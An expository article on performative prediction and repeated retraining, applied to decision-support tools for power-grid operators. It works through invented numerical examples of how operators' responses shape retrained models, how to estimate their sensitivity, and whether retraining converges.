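# Performative stability in automated systems retrained on the operators who use them

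## Background: models that change the people they learn from

A predictive model can influence the data on which its owners later retrain it. Such a model is performatively stable when it is the best available fit to the data that people produce while it is in use, so that retraining on those data returns the same model. Researchers developed the mathematics with lenders, online platforms and schools in mind. It is also relevant to control rooms, where a learning system can advise the people who run a power grid or a water network and then learn from what they do.

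An operator is a professional who supervises automated infrastructure and can accept, adjust or override what the system does. For example, a tool might propose how many megawatts (MW) to shift away from an overloaded power line. The operator changes the figure and carries out the shift, and a log records the result. Some months later, engineers fit a new version of the tool to the log.

Some invented numbers show what can happen next. Before the tool existed, operators shifted 60 MW on average in a certain recurring situation, and the first version, trained on that habit, proposes 60. Seeing a proposal changes how operators decide. They now take four-fifths of the proposed figure and add a 20 MW margin of their own, so they set 68 on average. The second version therefore proposes 68, and operators set 74.4. The third proposes 74.4, and they set about 79.5. The proposals approach 100 in smaller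 and smaller steps but never exceed it, because four-fifths of 100 plus 20 is 100. At that level, the tool matches its operators as closely as any fixed proposal could, but nobody in the loop has checked whether the line needed 60 MW or 100.

TenneT, which runs the high-voltage grid in the Netherlands and much of Germany, has deployed the first half of this loop, a tool called GridOptions that recommends actions to manage congestion up to a day ahead. *Designing for Human-AI Teaming in Power System Control Room Decision Support* (Koster, Viebahn and Niforatos, 2026) describes information as flowing only from the tool to the operator. The retraining half of the loop is therefore an illustration here, not a description of TenneT's practice.

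### The definitions in words and in symbols

A model has adjustable parameters, written θ (theta). In the example θ is a single number, the proposal. Each case in the log is a pair z = (x, y), where x describes the situation and y is what the operator did. The loss ℓ(z; θ) is a number that measures how badly the model with parameters θ predicts case z, and a common choice is the squared difference, here (y − θ)². Averaging the loss over all the cases that a distribution D makes likely gives the risk:

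Risk(θ, D) = average of ℓ(z; θ) over cases z drawn from D.

Ordinary machine learning treats D as fixed. In performative prediction, the deployed model changes the data or the outcomes it predicts. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2021) therefore replaces the fixed D with a distribution map, D(θ), which gives the data that people produce in response to each deployed model θ. In the example, D(θ) is a spread of settings centred on 20 + 0.8θ. The engineer does not normally know this map, and can learn about it directly only by deploying a model and looking at the data that come back.

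Repeated retraining, also called repeated risk minimization, fits each new model to the data produced under the previous one:

θₜ₊₁ = the θ that minimises Risk(θ, D(θₜ)).

With squared loss the best single number is the average, which is why each version in the example proposes the average setting from the round before. A model θₛ is performatively stable if this step leaves it where it is:

θₛ = the θ that minimises Risk(θ, D(θₛ)).

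One can check whether a model is stable with little effort by collecting data while it is running, refitting, and seeing whether the refitted model does any better on those data. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner's (2023) survey *Performative Prediction*, which shares its main title with the founding paper, compares stable points to echo chambers, because the data at such a point never contradict the model that produced them.

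Performative risk puts the model and its own consequences together. It is the average loss of a model on the data that its own deployment produces:

PR(θ) = Risk(θ, D(θ)).

A model θₒ is performatively optimal if it has the lowest performative risk of all available models, so PR(θₒ) cannot exceed PR(θₛ). Optimality is much harder to certify than stability, because data gathered under one model generally do not show how operators would behave under another.

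If people do not react to the model, stable and optimal models are the same. Suppose the operators ignore the tool and shift 60 MW on average whatever it proposes. Then D(θ) is the same distribution D for every θ, so stable and optimal models both minimise Risk(θ, D), as in ordinary supervised learning. The first fit gives 60, and so does every later fit. Once people do react, θ affects the performative risk through both the loss and the data. The stability condition compares models on fixed data, while optimality also accounts for how the data change with the model.

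Hardt and Mendler-Dünner split the performative risk to make the double role visible. Let φ be the model now in use and θ a candidate to replace it:

PR(θ) = Risk(θ, D(φ)) + [Risk(θ, D(θ)) − Risk(θ, D(φ))].

The first term is the candidate's risk on today's data, and lowering it is learning. The bracket is the change in risk caused by the change in people's behaviour, and lowering it is steering. In the control room with φ = 60, operators now set 68 MW on average. A candidate that proposes 68 MW has no error on today's data apart from the operators' natural scatter, but after deployment they will set 74.4 MW on average, so it will miss by 6.4 MW. A candidate that proposes 100 MW is off by 32 MW on today's data, but after deployment operators will set 100 MW on average, and that improvement comes entirely from steering.

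In this example, the stable model is also performatively optimal because the proposal does not affect how much the operators differ from one another. If lower proposals made them agree more closely, some model below 100 MW would have a lower performative risk. But the stable model is optimal only under the chosen loss, which is based on agreement with operators. Judging whether 100 MW was the right amount to shift requires a reference outcome, a measure of the right decision that does not depend on what operators did, such as an engineering study or a reconstruction after the event.

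One further quantity recurs throughout the theory. The sensitivity ε is an upper bound on how far the data move for each unit of change in the deployed model:

W(D(θ), D(θ′)) ≤ ε‖θ − θ′‖ for every pair of models θ and θ′.

Here ‖θ − θ′‖ is the distance between the two sets of parameters, and W is the earth mover's distance, the smallest average distance that the cases in one distribution must move to turn it into the other. If the scatter stays the same, the operators in the example have ε = 0.8, because raising the proposal by 1 MW moves their settings by 0.8 MW. Perdomo and colleagues proved that retraining converges when ε is small enough relative to certain properties of the loss.

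### From economic forecasts to retrained models

The problem is older than machine learning. In 1928 the economist Oskar Morgenstern, later a founder of game theory, argued that accurate economic forecasting was impossible with the tools of economics and statistics alone, because publishing an authoritative forecast would set off economic activity that altered the outcome. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner give modern examples of predictions that make themselves false and predictions that make themselves true. When a traffic service predicts that a road will be clear, drivers take that road and it fills up. A video platform displays a clip prominently if it predicts that a visitor will like it, which makes the visitor more likely to watch.

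In 1954, Grunberg and Modigliani, in *The Predictability of Social Events* (1954), and Herbert Simon gave a formal answer to the question of whether a forecaster could publish a figure that changes what people do and still comes true. Grunberg and Modigliani worked on prices, and Simon worked on election forecasts that draw voters towards the leader or the underdog.

Let p be the published forecast and R(p) the outcome that follows it, both on a scale from 0 to 1. The forecast comes true if R(p) = p. If R is continuous, at least one forecast comes true. Because outcomes lie between 0 and 1, R(p) − p is at least zero when p = 0 and at most zero when p = 1, so by the intermediate value theorem it is exactly zero at some p from 0 to 1. On a graph of outcome against forecast, this is a point where the curve of R meets the diagonal. When several quantities are forecast at once, the same conclusion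 follows from Brouwer's fixed-point theorem.

The argument requires that R's values stay within bounds and that R never jumps, but operators' responses may well jump. *Formalizing questions about feedback loops from model predictions* (2021), a commentary on the performative framework, raises the case of an update so different from the last version that people stop trusting the model and make every decision themselves. A small change in parameters could then cause a disproportionately large change in response. Suppose the operators in the control-room example behave as before for proposals up to 90 MW, but above 90 MW they disregard the tool and go back to 60 MW. Retraining then raises the proposal from 60 to about 91.6 MW in seven rounds, the operators abandon the tool, the ninth model proposes 60 MW, and the climb begins again. No proposal is stable, because the operators always set more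 than the tool proposes when the proposal is 90 MW or less, and always set less when it is higher.

Even where a self-consistent forecast exists, the theorem does not provide a way to reach it. The philosopher Roger Buck had read it as claiming that successive forecasts, each corrected for the reaction to the one before, close in on the truth. Grunberg and Modigliani replied in *Reflexive Prediction* (1965) that he had misunderstood the theorem, which establishes that a correct forecast exists whether or not any such sequence converges. Repeated retraining is such a sequence, so the 1954 theorem does not show whether it will settle. Calculating the correct forecast directly is also hard, because the forecaster would have to know R, including how far people will believe the forecast. Palacio-Vera (2023), in *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions*, points out that forecasters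 may therefore never learn the correct figure even if there is one. Jordan (1980), in *On the predictability of economic events*, considered richer settings and found that even in well-behaved economies, a statistically correct public prediction may not exist unless it rests on a very narrow class of data.

More recently, Perdomo (2025) proved in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* that a learner can efficiently find predictions that pass a chosen set of accuracy tests even if R is discontinuous. The error shrinks roughly as one over the square root of the number of observed responses, and the method draws its predictions partly at random. The weakest test, which is the standard of 1954, requires only that predictions and outcomes agree on average. With the distrustful operators, a tool can pass it and still be wrong every time. Suppose the tool proposes 90 MW fifteen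 times and slightly more than 90 once. The operators set 92 fifteen times and 60 once, which averages exactly 90. Each proposal is off by 2 MW or about 30. Stronger tests would catch this, but Perdomo also shows that predictions can pass very strong tests and still explain none of the variation in outcomes. His theorem covers only cases where the prediction changes the outcome y and not the situation x, which is a poor fit for a control room.

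Computer scientists came to the subject by studying people who game classifiers. In *Strategic Classification*, Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues (2015) set up a game between a Jury, who publishes a rule for sorting inputs, and a Contestant, who sees the rule and may then alter his input, at a cost, to get a better result. The Jury wants to classify the original input correctly. For one natural class of cost functions, Hardt and colleagues found efficient algorithms that come close to the lowest achievable error. For general cost functions, they proved that designing even an approximately optimal rule is computationally intractable. In this literature, a strategic response is a change of behaviour or inputs that people choose, at some cost, to get a result they want from the model, as when a family buys books because a school's model counts the books in a household.

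Perdomo and colleagues circulated their framework in 2020 and showed that it includes strategic classification as a special case. They needed to specify only how much the data shift when the model changes, not why people change or what they give up by changing. Their framework treats retraining as a process that may converge, whereas practitioners had long treated it as a chore of keeping up with drifting data. *Dissecting Performative Prediction*, a survey of the field by Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues (2026), explains that the word "performative" comes from the philosophy of language, where it describes utterances that carry out an act, as saying "I promise" makes a promise.

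Hardt and Mendler-Dünner note that performative prediction differs from the economic theory of the 1950s, which considered one central forecast of one aggregate figure. A learned model makes many individual predictions, and people may change their features as well as their outcomes in response. The model also comes from a limited family, which may not contain a perfect predictor even if nobody reacts, so a stable model may not be optimal.

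### How operators differ from the people in the theory

Kehrenberg and colleagues guide readers through the field with three cases: a bank that scores loan applicants, a school district that predicts which pupils will graduate, and a navigation service that routes drivers. Each case involves a large population, most of whose members will never meet one another.

Control rooms have few operators. If one operator out of a dozen starts to reject a tool's proposals, the log changes noticeably, whereas one applicant who changes habits barely affects a bank's data. A change in the roster also changes the log noticeably, and this may be mistaken for a response to the new model.

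Operators are trained and work under rules. *Operator Insights and Usability Evaluation of Machine Learning Assistance*, a study of grid operators, lists entrenched procedures, regulation and the duty to keep supply reliable among the obstacles to new computational support. Operators' behavior therefore probably drifts less from month to month than that of a bank's customers, but changes for all operators at once when a procedure changes.

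Koster and colleagues describe operators organising a plan with others in the control room, in substations and at other companies. A poor proposal on the night shift can be common knowledge by morning, and people remember it. This fits poorly with the basic definition, in which the distribution map depends only on the deployed model, so deploying the same model twice must produce the same distribution of data, whatever happened in between. Some extensions of the framework allow for memory, but the first results do not.

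Operators also differ from the Contestant in motive. The Contestant wants a favourable verdict, correct or not, whereas an operator is responsible for the state of the grid and so has reason to want the right action, whatever the tool proposes. That removes much of the ordinary incentive to game the system, though perhaps not all of it. An operator who finds the proposals too bold might respond strategically, but with good intentions, by entering a pessimistic forecast to get a more cautious proposal.

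The most important difference is probably that operators change the plant. A loan applicant alters a form or a payment pattern, whereas an operator who directs a switching action by telephone alters the flows on the network, and those flows become the situation x that the tool is given an hour later. The action also makes it impossible to observe what would have happened without it. If the tool proposes a large shift, the operator makes it, and the line does not overload, nobody can tell from the log whether a smaller shift would have been enough.

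These consequences are inferences from how control rooms work. Koster and colleagues drew on two sessions in which TenneT's operators thought aloud while making decisions. The sessions are good evidence of how operators reason, but they don't show how repeated retraining affects them. The theory's evidence about people is also weaker than its proofs. Perdomo and colleagues tested their results starting from a real data set, but they used a model of how people would respond.

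An engineer who retrains such a system, or a reviewer who has to judge it, therefore has to work through these questions in order, since each answer depends on the ones before:

1. How do operators respond when the deployed model changes, by how much, and how soon?
2. Given that response, does repeated retraining settle, or does it cycle or run away?
3. If it settles, how does the stable model compare with the best one available?
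4. What does a good fit mean if the training labels are the operators' own decisions?
5. When should the engineer retrain, and on which data?
6. Which tests would find a fault that the settled system's own data cannot show?

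## Describing and measuring how operators respond to a deployed model

An engineer writing a distribution map for a control room has to decide what counts as the model, what counts as the data and what the loss compares. An invented one-parameter example illustrates these choices, and later sections return to it.

Suppose a tool holds a safety margin of θ percent on a power line, which means that it plans the flows so that θ percent of the line's rating stays free. Holding the margin takes work, because someone has to reroute power or ask a generator to change its output, and the crew on shift may decide to trim it. The log records y, the margin that the crew leaves in place. The crew leaves 16 percent on average when the tool holds 20, and 13 when the tool holds 15. If the response follows a straight line, y = a + bθ, then

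b = (16 − 13) ÷ (20 − 15) = 0.6

a = 16 − 0.6 × 20 = 4.

Here θ is the model, D(θ) is the distribution of recorded margins around 4 + 0.6θ, and the loss is (y − θ)², the squared gap between the margin the crew leaves, y, and the margin the tool holds, θ. A low loss means that the crew seldom corrects the tool by much. Only a reference outcome can show whether the margin suits the line.

A real tool may have thousands of parameters that its operators never see. Kehrenberg and colleagues note that the basic framework lets people react to exact parameter values, which simplifies the proofs but is unrealistic in most settings, where people see only predictions. They also describe variants in which people must respond identically to two models with identical outputs, which suits a control room better. The engineer can compare the margins that two versions would display in each of a fixed set of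 situations and use the average difference as the distance between the versions. Sensitivity is then the number of points the crew's margin moves for each point the displayed margin moves, which people can check.

Kehrenberg and colleagues also describe outcome performativity, a simpler special case in which the response to each instance depends only on the prediction for that instance. This assumption fails on a power grid because power that a crew keeps off one line flows over neighbouring lines. The margin on the first line therefore changes the conditions under which the tool sets margins on the others.

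Hardt and Mendler-Dünner stress that anyone who wants to recover the effect of predictions must record the predictions along with the situation and the outcome. For the margin tool, the log therefore has to include the version number, the margin shown on the screen and the time it appeared. It also has to keep raw measurements separate from values that operators typed in, and record who was on shift.

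### Four kinds of response

Every log of this kind records acceptance and override, but the choice is rarely a plain yes or no. GridOptions, the TenneT tool, produces about 20 to 30 plans for a day. In *GridOptions Tool*, Viebahn, Kop and colleagues (2024) leave the final choice to the operator, who may know things that were not available when the calculation ran. Operators also have preferences that predate any advice. When feasible, they favour the plan that keeps every busbar coupler (a switch that joins two sections of a substation) closed all day. If they pick that plan repeatedly, the engineer can't infer that the tool persuaded them. An acceptance after ten minutes of study also looks the same in the log as a reflexive one, unless the log includes the time taken and any simulations the operator ran first.

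Operators can also change the tool's inputs. They can't easily alter a measured flow, but they can type in a higher forecast or a lower line rating. This changes x and may leave y the same. Sensitivity bounds how much x and y together can shift, so an engineer who tracks only the operators' decisions will underestimate the sensitivity.

People may also run the plant closer to its limits because they trust the tool, or further from them because they don't. Part of this response is the reason for buying the tool. Viebahn and colleagues hope that GridOptions will find spare capacity, which would make room for maintenance and new customer connections. If it does, planners will presumably use that room, and next year's log will contain heavier flows without anyone having overridden the tool. The new flows will look like a busier grid, but the plant's own dynamics will have come to depend on the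 tool.

The last kind of response, a change in attention and skill, is the slowest. In *Towards an AI Assistant for Power Grid Operators*, Marot, Rozier and colleagues (2020) count over-reliance and loss of skill among the most damaging pitfalls for control rooms. The team works at RTE, the French transmission operator, and says operators have deep knowledge of the equipment and electrical behaviour of their own area, which persuasive recommendations could gradually erode. They base their warning on earlier automation research and did not measure the effect in RTE's operators. If they are right, the crew's b could rise from 0.6 to 0.8 over a few years with no change to the tool. The basic distribution map cannot represent that rise because it depends only on θ.

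### The strategic model, step by step

Some responses are deliberate. For strategic responses, in which people weigh the benefit of a change against its cost, Perdomo and colleagues write the distribution map as a procedure for producing one case:

1. Draw a case (x, y) from a base distribution, which describes people before they react to any model.
2. Replace x with the x′ that maximises u(x′, θ) − c(x′, x), where u is the benefit of presenting x′ to model θ and c is the cost of getting from x to x′.
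3. Record (x′, y).

In their simulation the people are loan applicants who want a low predicted risk of default. With one feature, the benefit is −θx′ and the cost is (x′ − x)²/(2ε), so small changes are cheap and large ones soon become prohibitive. Setting the derivative of benefit minus cost to zero gives −θ − (x′ − x)/ε = 0, and therefore

x′ = x − εθ.

Every applicant shifts by the same amount, εθ. Raising θ by one unit moves the data by ε units, so the constant that determines how easily applicants can manipulate their features is also the sensitivity of the distribution map. Features that people can't change, such as age, stay fixed. y also stays fixed, because improving the answers on a form doesn't make an applicant a safer borrower.

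The same algebra covers an operator who adjusts an input to get fewer alarms. Suppose each megawatt of forecast load that the operator enters adds θ nuisance alarms per shift. Entering d megawatts less avoids θd alarms. It also takes effort, since a colleague may ask for a reason, and suppose the operator dislikes this effort as much as d²/(2ε) alarms. The best choice is then d = εθ. With ε = 4 and θ = 0.5, the operator enters 2 MW less than the forecast. If the next version raises twice as many alarms per megawatt, the operator enters 4 MW less, and engineers who retrain on the entered forecasts will conclude that demand has fallen.

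For the margin tool, the operators choose y instead of x. Say the crew believes that 10 percent is enough on this line, all risks considered. Anything above 10 is needless work in its eyes, and the work grows faster than the margin because the cheap ways of freeing capacity run out first. Let it take (y − 10)² minutes per shift. Trimming the tool's margin costs effort too, because the crew has to run a simulation, make calls and write down a reason. Let that take 1.5(θ − y)² minutes. With the tool at 20, the crew can:

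- leave 20 in place, at a cost of 100 minutes of needless work;
- cut the margin all the way to 10, at a cost of 150 minutes of effort;
- stop at 16, at a cost of 36 minutes of work and 24 of effort, or 60 in total.

Stopping at 16 gives the smallest total. For a general θ, the total is smallest where 2(y − 10) = 3(θ − y), which gives y = 4 + 0.6θ, the line from the log.

The intercept, a = 4, is the margin the line gives at a setting of zero, which nobody has tried. It is easily confused with the margin the crew would keep without a tool, which is 10. The slope depends on the balance of the two costs: b = 1.5 ÷ (1 + 1.5) = 0.6. If a new interface cut the effort of trimming to 0.25(θ − y)² minutes, b would fall to 0.25 ÷ 1.25 = 0.2 and the crew would leave 12 at a setting of 20. Engineers can therefore change the distribution map a great deal by altering only the interface.

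The slope, b, also depends on an assumption about how much work it takes to hold each point of margin, which an engineer could easily get wrong. If every point took the same number of minutes, the crew would trim the same number of points at every setting, and b would be 1.

All of these results are derived mathematically for a hypothetical crew. They follow from the cost functions assumed for that crew, and nobody appears to have measured such functions in working operators.

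### Habit and anchoring

A crew can produce exactly the same line without weighing any costs. Marot and colleagues list anchoring, or over-reliance on the first piece of information a person sees, among the biases that can mislead an operator. Suppose the crew looks at the displayed margin and adjusts it towards its own idea of 10, but goes only two-fifths of the way. Then

y = θ + 0.4(10 − θ) = 4 + 0.6θ.

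A crew that always takes off four points has b = 1, and a crew that always leaves 16 has b = 0. Either habit would explain why the crew leaves 16 at a setting of 20, but neither would explain why it leaves 13 at a setting of 15.

Marot and colleagues explain this behaviour with the psychological theory that people think in two ways, one fast and intuitive, the other slow and deliberate. In familiar situations, people mostly accept their intuitive judgments. Novices have to deliberate more and can run out of time, while experts decide quickly and may overlook an unusual detail. b should therefore vary with experience, but the direction is hard to guess, because experts have firmer views of their own but may also give a routine proposal less thought.

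Engineers can't tell from the log alone whether a crew follows the tool to save effort or because of anchoring, but they could find out with two experiments. If they make overrides easier, a crew that was saving effort will follow the tool less closely, while an anchored crew should follow it about as closely as before. If they ask the crew to enter its own margin before the tool displays one, anchoring should weaken, while the effort of departing from the tool stays the same. The distinction matters to anyone who wants to reuse an old estimate of b after redesigning the screen.

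The closest measurement of such a response in people comes from an online experiment in *A Dynamic Model of Performative Human-ML Collaboration* (Sühr, Samadi and Farronato, 2024). Participants had three minutes to solve each of ten knapsack problems, in which they tried to choose the most valuable combination from 18 items without exceeding a weight limit. The researchers randomly assigned each participant to receive either no advice or advice from one of six models, whose solutions ranged from about 72 to 92 percent of the best possible value. Each group with advice had between 64 and 194 members.

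People reached 89.4 percent of the best possible value with the worst model and 92.6 percent with the best. A 20-point improvement in the advice raised human performance by about 3 points, a slope of roughly 0.16. This slope is not directly comparable to b in the margin example, because it relates decision quality to advice quality, while b relates one setting to another. The result shows that it is possible to measure how people respond to a series of model versions, and that the response in this task was weak. People who had no advice scored 90.9 percent, slightly above those with the worst model, but that difference could easily be chance.

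Two further results bear on motive. Sühr and colleagues found that the size of the bonus had no detectable effect on performance, although they tested this only on people without advice. Some participants also submitted solutions worth less than the one the model recommended, even though the screen showed both values and the mistake cost them money. Someone carefully maximising their pay would not do this. However, the participants were members of the public who had received only a short tutorial, and a professional responsible for a grid may behave differently.

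### What existing assistants learn from their users

To measure how operators respond to a model in a real control room, engineers need a tool that is in service, changes from time to time, and records what its users see and do. Few of the operator assistants described in published work are in service.

*Power Grid Topology Control* (2026), a review of methods for rerouting power by switching, names GridOptions as the first decision-support tool for such actions in real control rooms. The tool's first version covered part of the Dutch 110 kV network with nine controllable substations. Operators use it in the evening, when they check the next day's plan, and can wait about an hour for the results. It calculates power flows for all the configurations in its scope, keeps those that stay within limits for long stretches of the day, and searches for sequences of them that score well on a weighted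 set of conflicting aims, such as lighter loading and fewer switching actions. It draws many sets of weights at random to produce a variety of plans.

None of these steps, as Viebahn and colleagues describe them, fits anything to operators' past choices. The developers did get human feedback by working closely with operators and comparing the plans with strategies that operators already knew. Leyli-abadi, Bessa and colleagues (2025) confirm in *A Conceptual Framework for AI-based Decision Systems in Critical Infrastructures* that the tool only gives advice, and they list co-learning between operators and AI among the things that still need development. Developers could still close the loop by hand. If they noticed which plans operators tend to choose and restricted the random weights accordingly, those weights would become θ, and the operators' choices would become training data even though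 nobody had decided to retrain a model.

Other assistants for grid operators are at an earlier stage. *Power Grid Congestion Management via Topology Optimization with AlphaZero* (2022), a typical example, demonstrates a tool that ranks switching actions in less than a second. The operator then tests the candidates in a simulation and picks one. Marot and colleagues proposed a more ambitious assistant that would exchange information with operators, with people and machine adapting to each other, but they presented it as a vision for future development.

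Leyli-abadi and colleagues mention two railway systems: the Rail Control System of the Swiss Federal Railways, which monitors traffic in real time and offers routing options, and an automatic dispatching assistant at Germany's Deutsche Bahn. They say that conventional systems like these rely heavily on operations research, the mathematics of scheduling and allocation. More recently, researchers have trained learning agents in simulators such as Flatland. In air traffic control, controllers keep the final responsibility for safety, and researchers have been developing tools to reduce their workload. Some of these tools plan traffic flows up to seven days ahead so that people have time to review the recommendations. Leyli-abadi and colleagues don't say how often any of these tools are updated. Their proposed framework includes learning from operators' actions as one of its eight functions.

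NESO, the system operator for Great Britain, came to a similar conclusion when it benchmarked products that optimise grid configurations. It found that a handful of transmission operators were in early, promising stages with machine learning, but that the products were not integrated with the systems control rooms use to monitor and operate the grid. This makes measurement harder if one system stores what the tool proposed and another stores what the operator did, because someone has to match the two records case by case before any y can be compared with θ.

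The evidence therefore includes no example of a control room that already retrains an assistant on its operators' decisions. Engineers still have time to start recording displayed proposals before the first retrained version arrives, which will give them a baseline.

### Estimating the slope

Perdomo and colleagues define D(θ) as the data that result when someone sets the model to θ. Data logged when the model happened to be at θ may be quite different. Suppose the tool holds a margin of 20 percent on windy days and 15 on calm ones, and the crew's logged margins are 18 and 13. The apparent slope is 5 ÷ 5 = 1, as if the crew matched every change in the tool's margin. But a crew that worries about wind would leave a wider margin on windy days anyway. If that worry accounts for two of the five points, the true slope is 3 ÷ 5 = 0.6.

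More data of the same kind would not help, because the log contains no windy day with a setting of 15. Mendler-Dünner, Ding and Wang (2022), in *Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions*, trace the difficulty to the fact that a prediction is usually a fixed function of the inputs, so its effect and theirs are hard to pull apart. They identify three situations in which the separation can succeed:

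- The predictions contain some randomness. The tool could hold 18 or 22 instead of 20, by lot, on otherwise similar days.
- The predictions come in steps. If the tool rounds to the nearest 5 percent, two nearly identical days can fall on either side of a threshold and receive different margins.
- The deployed model is overparameterised, meaning that it is more flexible than the data require. Roughly speaking, its predictions then vary in ways that the direct effect of the situation can't account for.

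These results show when the effect can be identified in principle, and each depends on assumptions about how people respond. The first is the easiest to defend for a control room, provided that engineers choose at random only among settings already approved in their safety studies.

The simplest design compares operators' behavior before and after an update to the tool, but it can't separate the effect of the update from the effects of other changes. Suppose engineers lower the setting from 20 to 15 in October, and the crew's margin drops from 16 in September to 12 in November. The estimate is 4 ÷ 5 = 0.8. But rising autumn demand makes a margin harder to hold, so the crew might have trimmed a point without the update. Staffing changes can distort the estimate in the same way, for instance if two experienced operators retire that month. Longer trends can also distort it. Koster (2025), in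 *Advancing Power Grid Decision-Making*, a master's thesis written at TenneT, reports that renewable generation has brought the company's operators more frequent interventions and tighter margins. A comparison over two years would attribute some of that tightening to the tool.

A staggered rollout deals with changes that affect everyone. Engineers update one desk first and leave another on the old version for a while:

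| | September | November | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Desk A (setting falls from 20 to 15) | 16 | 12 | −4 |
| Desk B (setting stays at 20) | 16 | 15 | −1 |

Desk B lost one point without any update, so the update explains only three of the four points that desk A lost, and b = 3 ÷ 5 = 0.6. The calculation assumes that the two desks would otherwise have moved in parallel, which is plausible if they handle similar parts of the network but doubtful if one has all the solar farms. It also assumes that desk B did not react to the update on desk A. That is a strong assumption in a control room, because crews rotate between desks and talk to each other, and changing the margin on one desk's lines also changes the flows on the other's. If there are too few desks to stagger updates, engineers can switch a single desk between two approved settings in randomly chosen weeks and discard the data from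 the first days after each switch, in case the crew is still adjusting.

Simulator trials remove differences in season and demand, because every crew can face the same recorded day. The researcher can assign settings at random, as Sühr and colleagues did, and can try some that would be unsafe on the real network. But the trials are less realistic than live operation, because mistakes don't cut off anyone's power, crews know that someone is watching, and an afternoon is too short to show how habits form. Researchers can sensibly use a simulator to find out whether the response is roughly linear, then check the slope in live operation.

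Researchers can also simulate the operators. Hajnorouzi, Rakow and Fränzle (2025), in *Model Learning for Adjusting the Level of Automation in HCPS*, point out that passive logs are usually incomplete and may lack the rare actions that matter most for safety. They queried a computer model of human cognition in a driving scenario and used its responses to build a simplified model of its behaviour. Such a model can suggest where a crew might respond oddly, but its slope describes the cognitive model and still has to be confirmed in a trial with real operators.

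### How much a small crew can tell

Even a well-designed comparison is noisy when only a few people take part. Suppose a control room has twelve crews. Engineers give six of them the tool at 20 and six the tool at 15, and record 20 shifts for each crew. A crew's margin varies from shift to shift with a standard deviation of 3 points, and the crews' own averages differ from one another with a standard deviation of 2. The standard error of b, its typical error from chance alone, is then

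√(2 × (2²/6 + 3²/120)) ÷ 5 ≈ 0.24.

An estimate of 0.6 would be compatible with any true value from about 0.1 to 1.1. Longer trials would barely narrow this range, because the error comes almost entirely from which crews happened to be in which group. Even with an unlimited number of shifts, the error would still be 0.23.

It is much better to have each crew work with both settings, ten shifts with one and ten with the other, in random order. Differences between crews then cancel, and if all crews have the same slope the standard error falls to

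√(2 × 3²/120) ÷ 5 ≈ 0.08,

which narrows the range to roughly 0.45 to 0.75 with no extra shifts. Doubling the gap between the two settings would halve the error again, if both settings are safe. An analysis that treated all 240 shifts in the first design as independent would report about 0.09 instead of 0.24, and it would be wrong. Sühr and colleagues guarded against this mistake by calculating their errors at the level of the person and not of the single decision, and an engineer should do the same with crews.

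Kehrenberg and colleagues describe a general method, due to Lin and Zrnic, that starts by deploying a range of models and fitting an assumed form of distribution map to the responses. Statistical error shrinks as data accumulate, but misspecification error remains if the assumed form is wrong. The margin example assumes a straight line, which two settings can't test because a straight line passes through any two points.

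A third setting can show whether the slope changes. Suppose engineers also try 25, and the crew leaves 20.5. The slope is 0.6 between 15 and 20 but 4.5 ÷ 5 = 0.9 between 20 and 25, perhaps because trimming a very large margin requires a supervisor's signature. An engineer who had tried only 15 and 25 would have reported 0.75. The sensitivity ε must be at least as large as the steepest slope, so here it is at least 0.9. It could be higher, because the earth mover's distance between two distributions is at least the gap between their averages and can exceed it if the spread or the inputs also change.

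Trials of this sort can therefore prove a lower bound on operators' sensitivity. The convergence theorem requires an upper bound, which depends on an assumption about how operators behave at settings nobody has tried. No existing data set can justify that assumption for operators. Kehrenberg and colleagues knew of no published work that had collected a distribution map by deploying a series of models in the real world, although a few studies with real data come close in settings where the model affects only the outcome.

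## Checking whether repeated retraining settles

An engineer who has estimated how closely a crew follows the tool can work out where retraining will lead. In the margin example, the crew leaves a + bθ percent free on average when the tool holds θ. With squared loss, the refitted margin is simply the crew's average, so every round of retraining replaces θ with a + bθ. A margin is stable when a + bθ = θ, which gives θₛ = a ÷ (1 − b) unless b is exactly 1. The tool's distance from that point follows a simple rule:

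θₜ₊₁ − θₛ = b(θₜ − θₛ).

Each round multiplies the distance by b. If b lies between −1 and 1, the distance shrinks towards zero from any starting point. If b is above 1 or below −1, the distance grows, even though a stable margin exists.

### Three crews and the logs they leave

The three invented crews in this table all have a stable margin of 10 percent, but retraining reaches it with only one of them.

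| Crew's average margin | Tool's margin, version by version | Pattern in the log |
|---|---|---|
| 4 + 0.6θ | 20, 16, 13.6, 12.16, 11.30, … | Drift in one direction, in shrinking steps |
| 22 − 1.2θ | 12, 7.6, 12.88, 6.54, 14.15, … | Swings that widen |
| −2 + 1.2θ | 8, 7.6, 7.12, 6.54, 5.85, … | Drift in one direction, in growing steps |

With b = 0.6, the tool comes within half a point of 10 after six rounds, or a year and a half if engineers retrain every quarter. With b = 0.9 and the same distance to cover, it would need 29 rounds, or more than seven years. A tool that settles in theory may therefore still be changing when it is due for replacement. The crew's corrections shrink as the tool approaches the stable margin, from 4 points to 2.4 and then 1.44. They would shrink in the same way if the stable margin were dangerously low, so a reviewer who takes this as evidence that the tool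 is getting better at protecting the line could be wrong.

A crew might have a slope of −1.2 if it thought a wide margin meant the tool was too cautious and a narrow one meant it was too risky. Retraining then cuts the margin by 4.4 points in one version and raises it by 5.28 in the next. Operators would probably notice these reversals, but an annual report might not show them if it gave only the average, which is 9.76 percent for the first four versions. Alternation alone doesn't mean that retraining has failed. With a response of 16 − 0.6θ and a starting margin of 20, the next margins are 4, 13.6, 7.84 and 11.30, and they converge on 10.

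The crew with b = 1.2 is harder to spot because its corrections start small, growing from 0.4 points to 0.48 and then 0.58. All three are much smaller than the first correction of the crew that settles. If the tool started at 12, the same crew would push it up to 12.4 and then 12.88. The tool would stay where it started only if it started at exactly 10.

Real tools have limits on their settings, and these can hide a runaway. Suppose engineers don't allow margins below 5 percent. At the sixth retraining, the crew with b = 1.2 has an average of about 4.03, so the tool moves to 5 and stays there. The model is now performatively stable, since no permitted margin fits the crew's data better. The crew's corrections still reveal the problem, because the crew leaves 4 percent when the tool holds 5, lowering the margin in every round. At a stable point inside the limits, the corrections would average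 zero. If the permitted range were 5 to 15 percent, retraining on the crew with b = −1.2 would eventually move the tool back and forth between the two limits.

Engineers can estimate b from three successive versions by dividing the second change in the tool's margin by the first. For the crew that settles, this gives (13.6 − 16) ÷ (16 − 20) = 0.6. The calculation assumes that nothing else changed between versions, so seasonal and staffing changes can distort it, as they can any before-and-after comparison.

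### The general theorem

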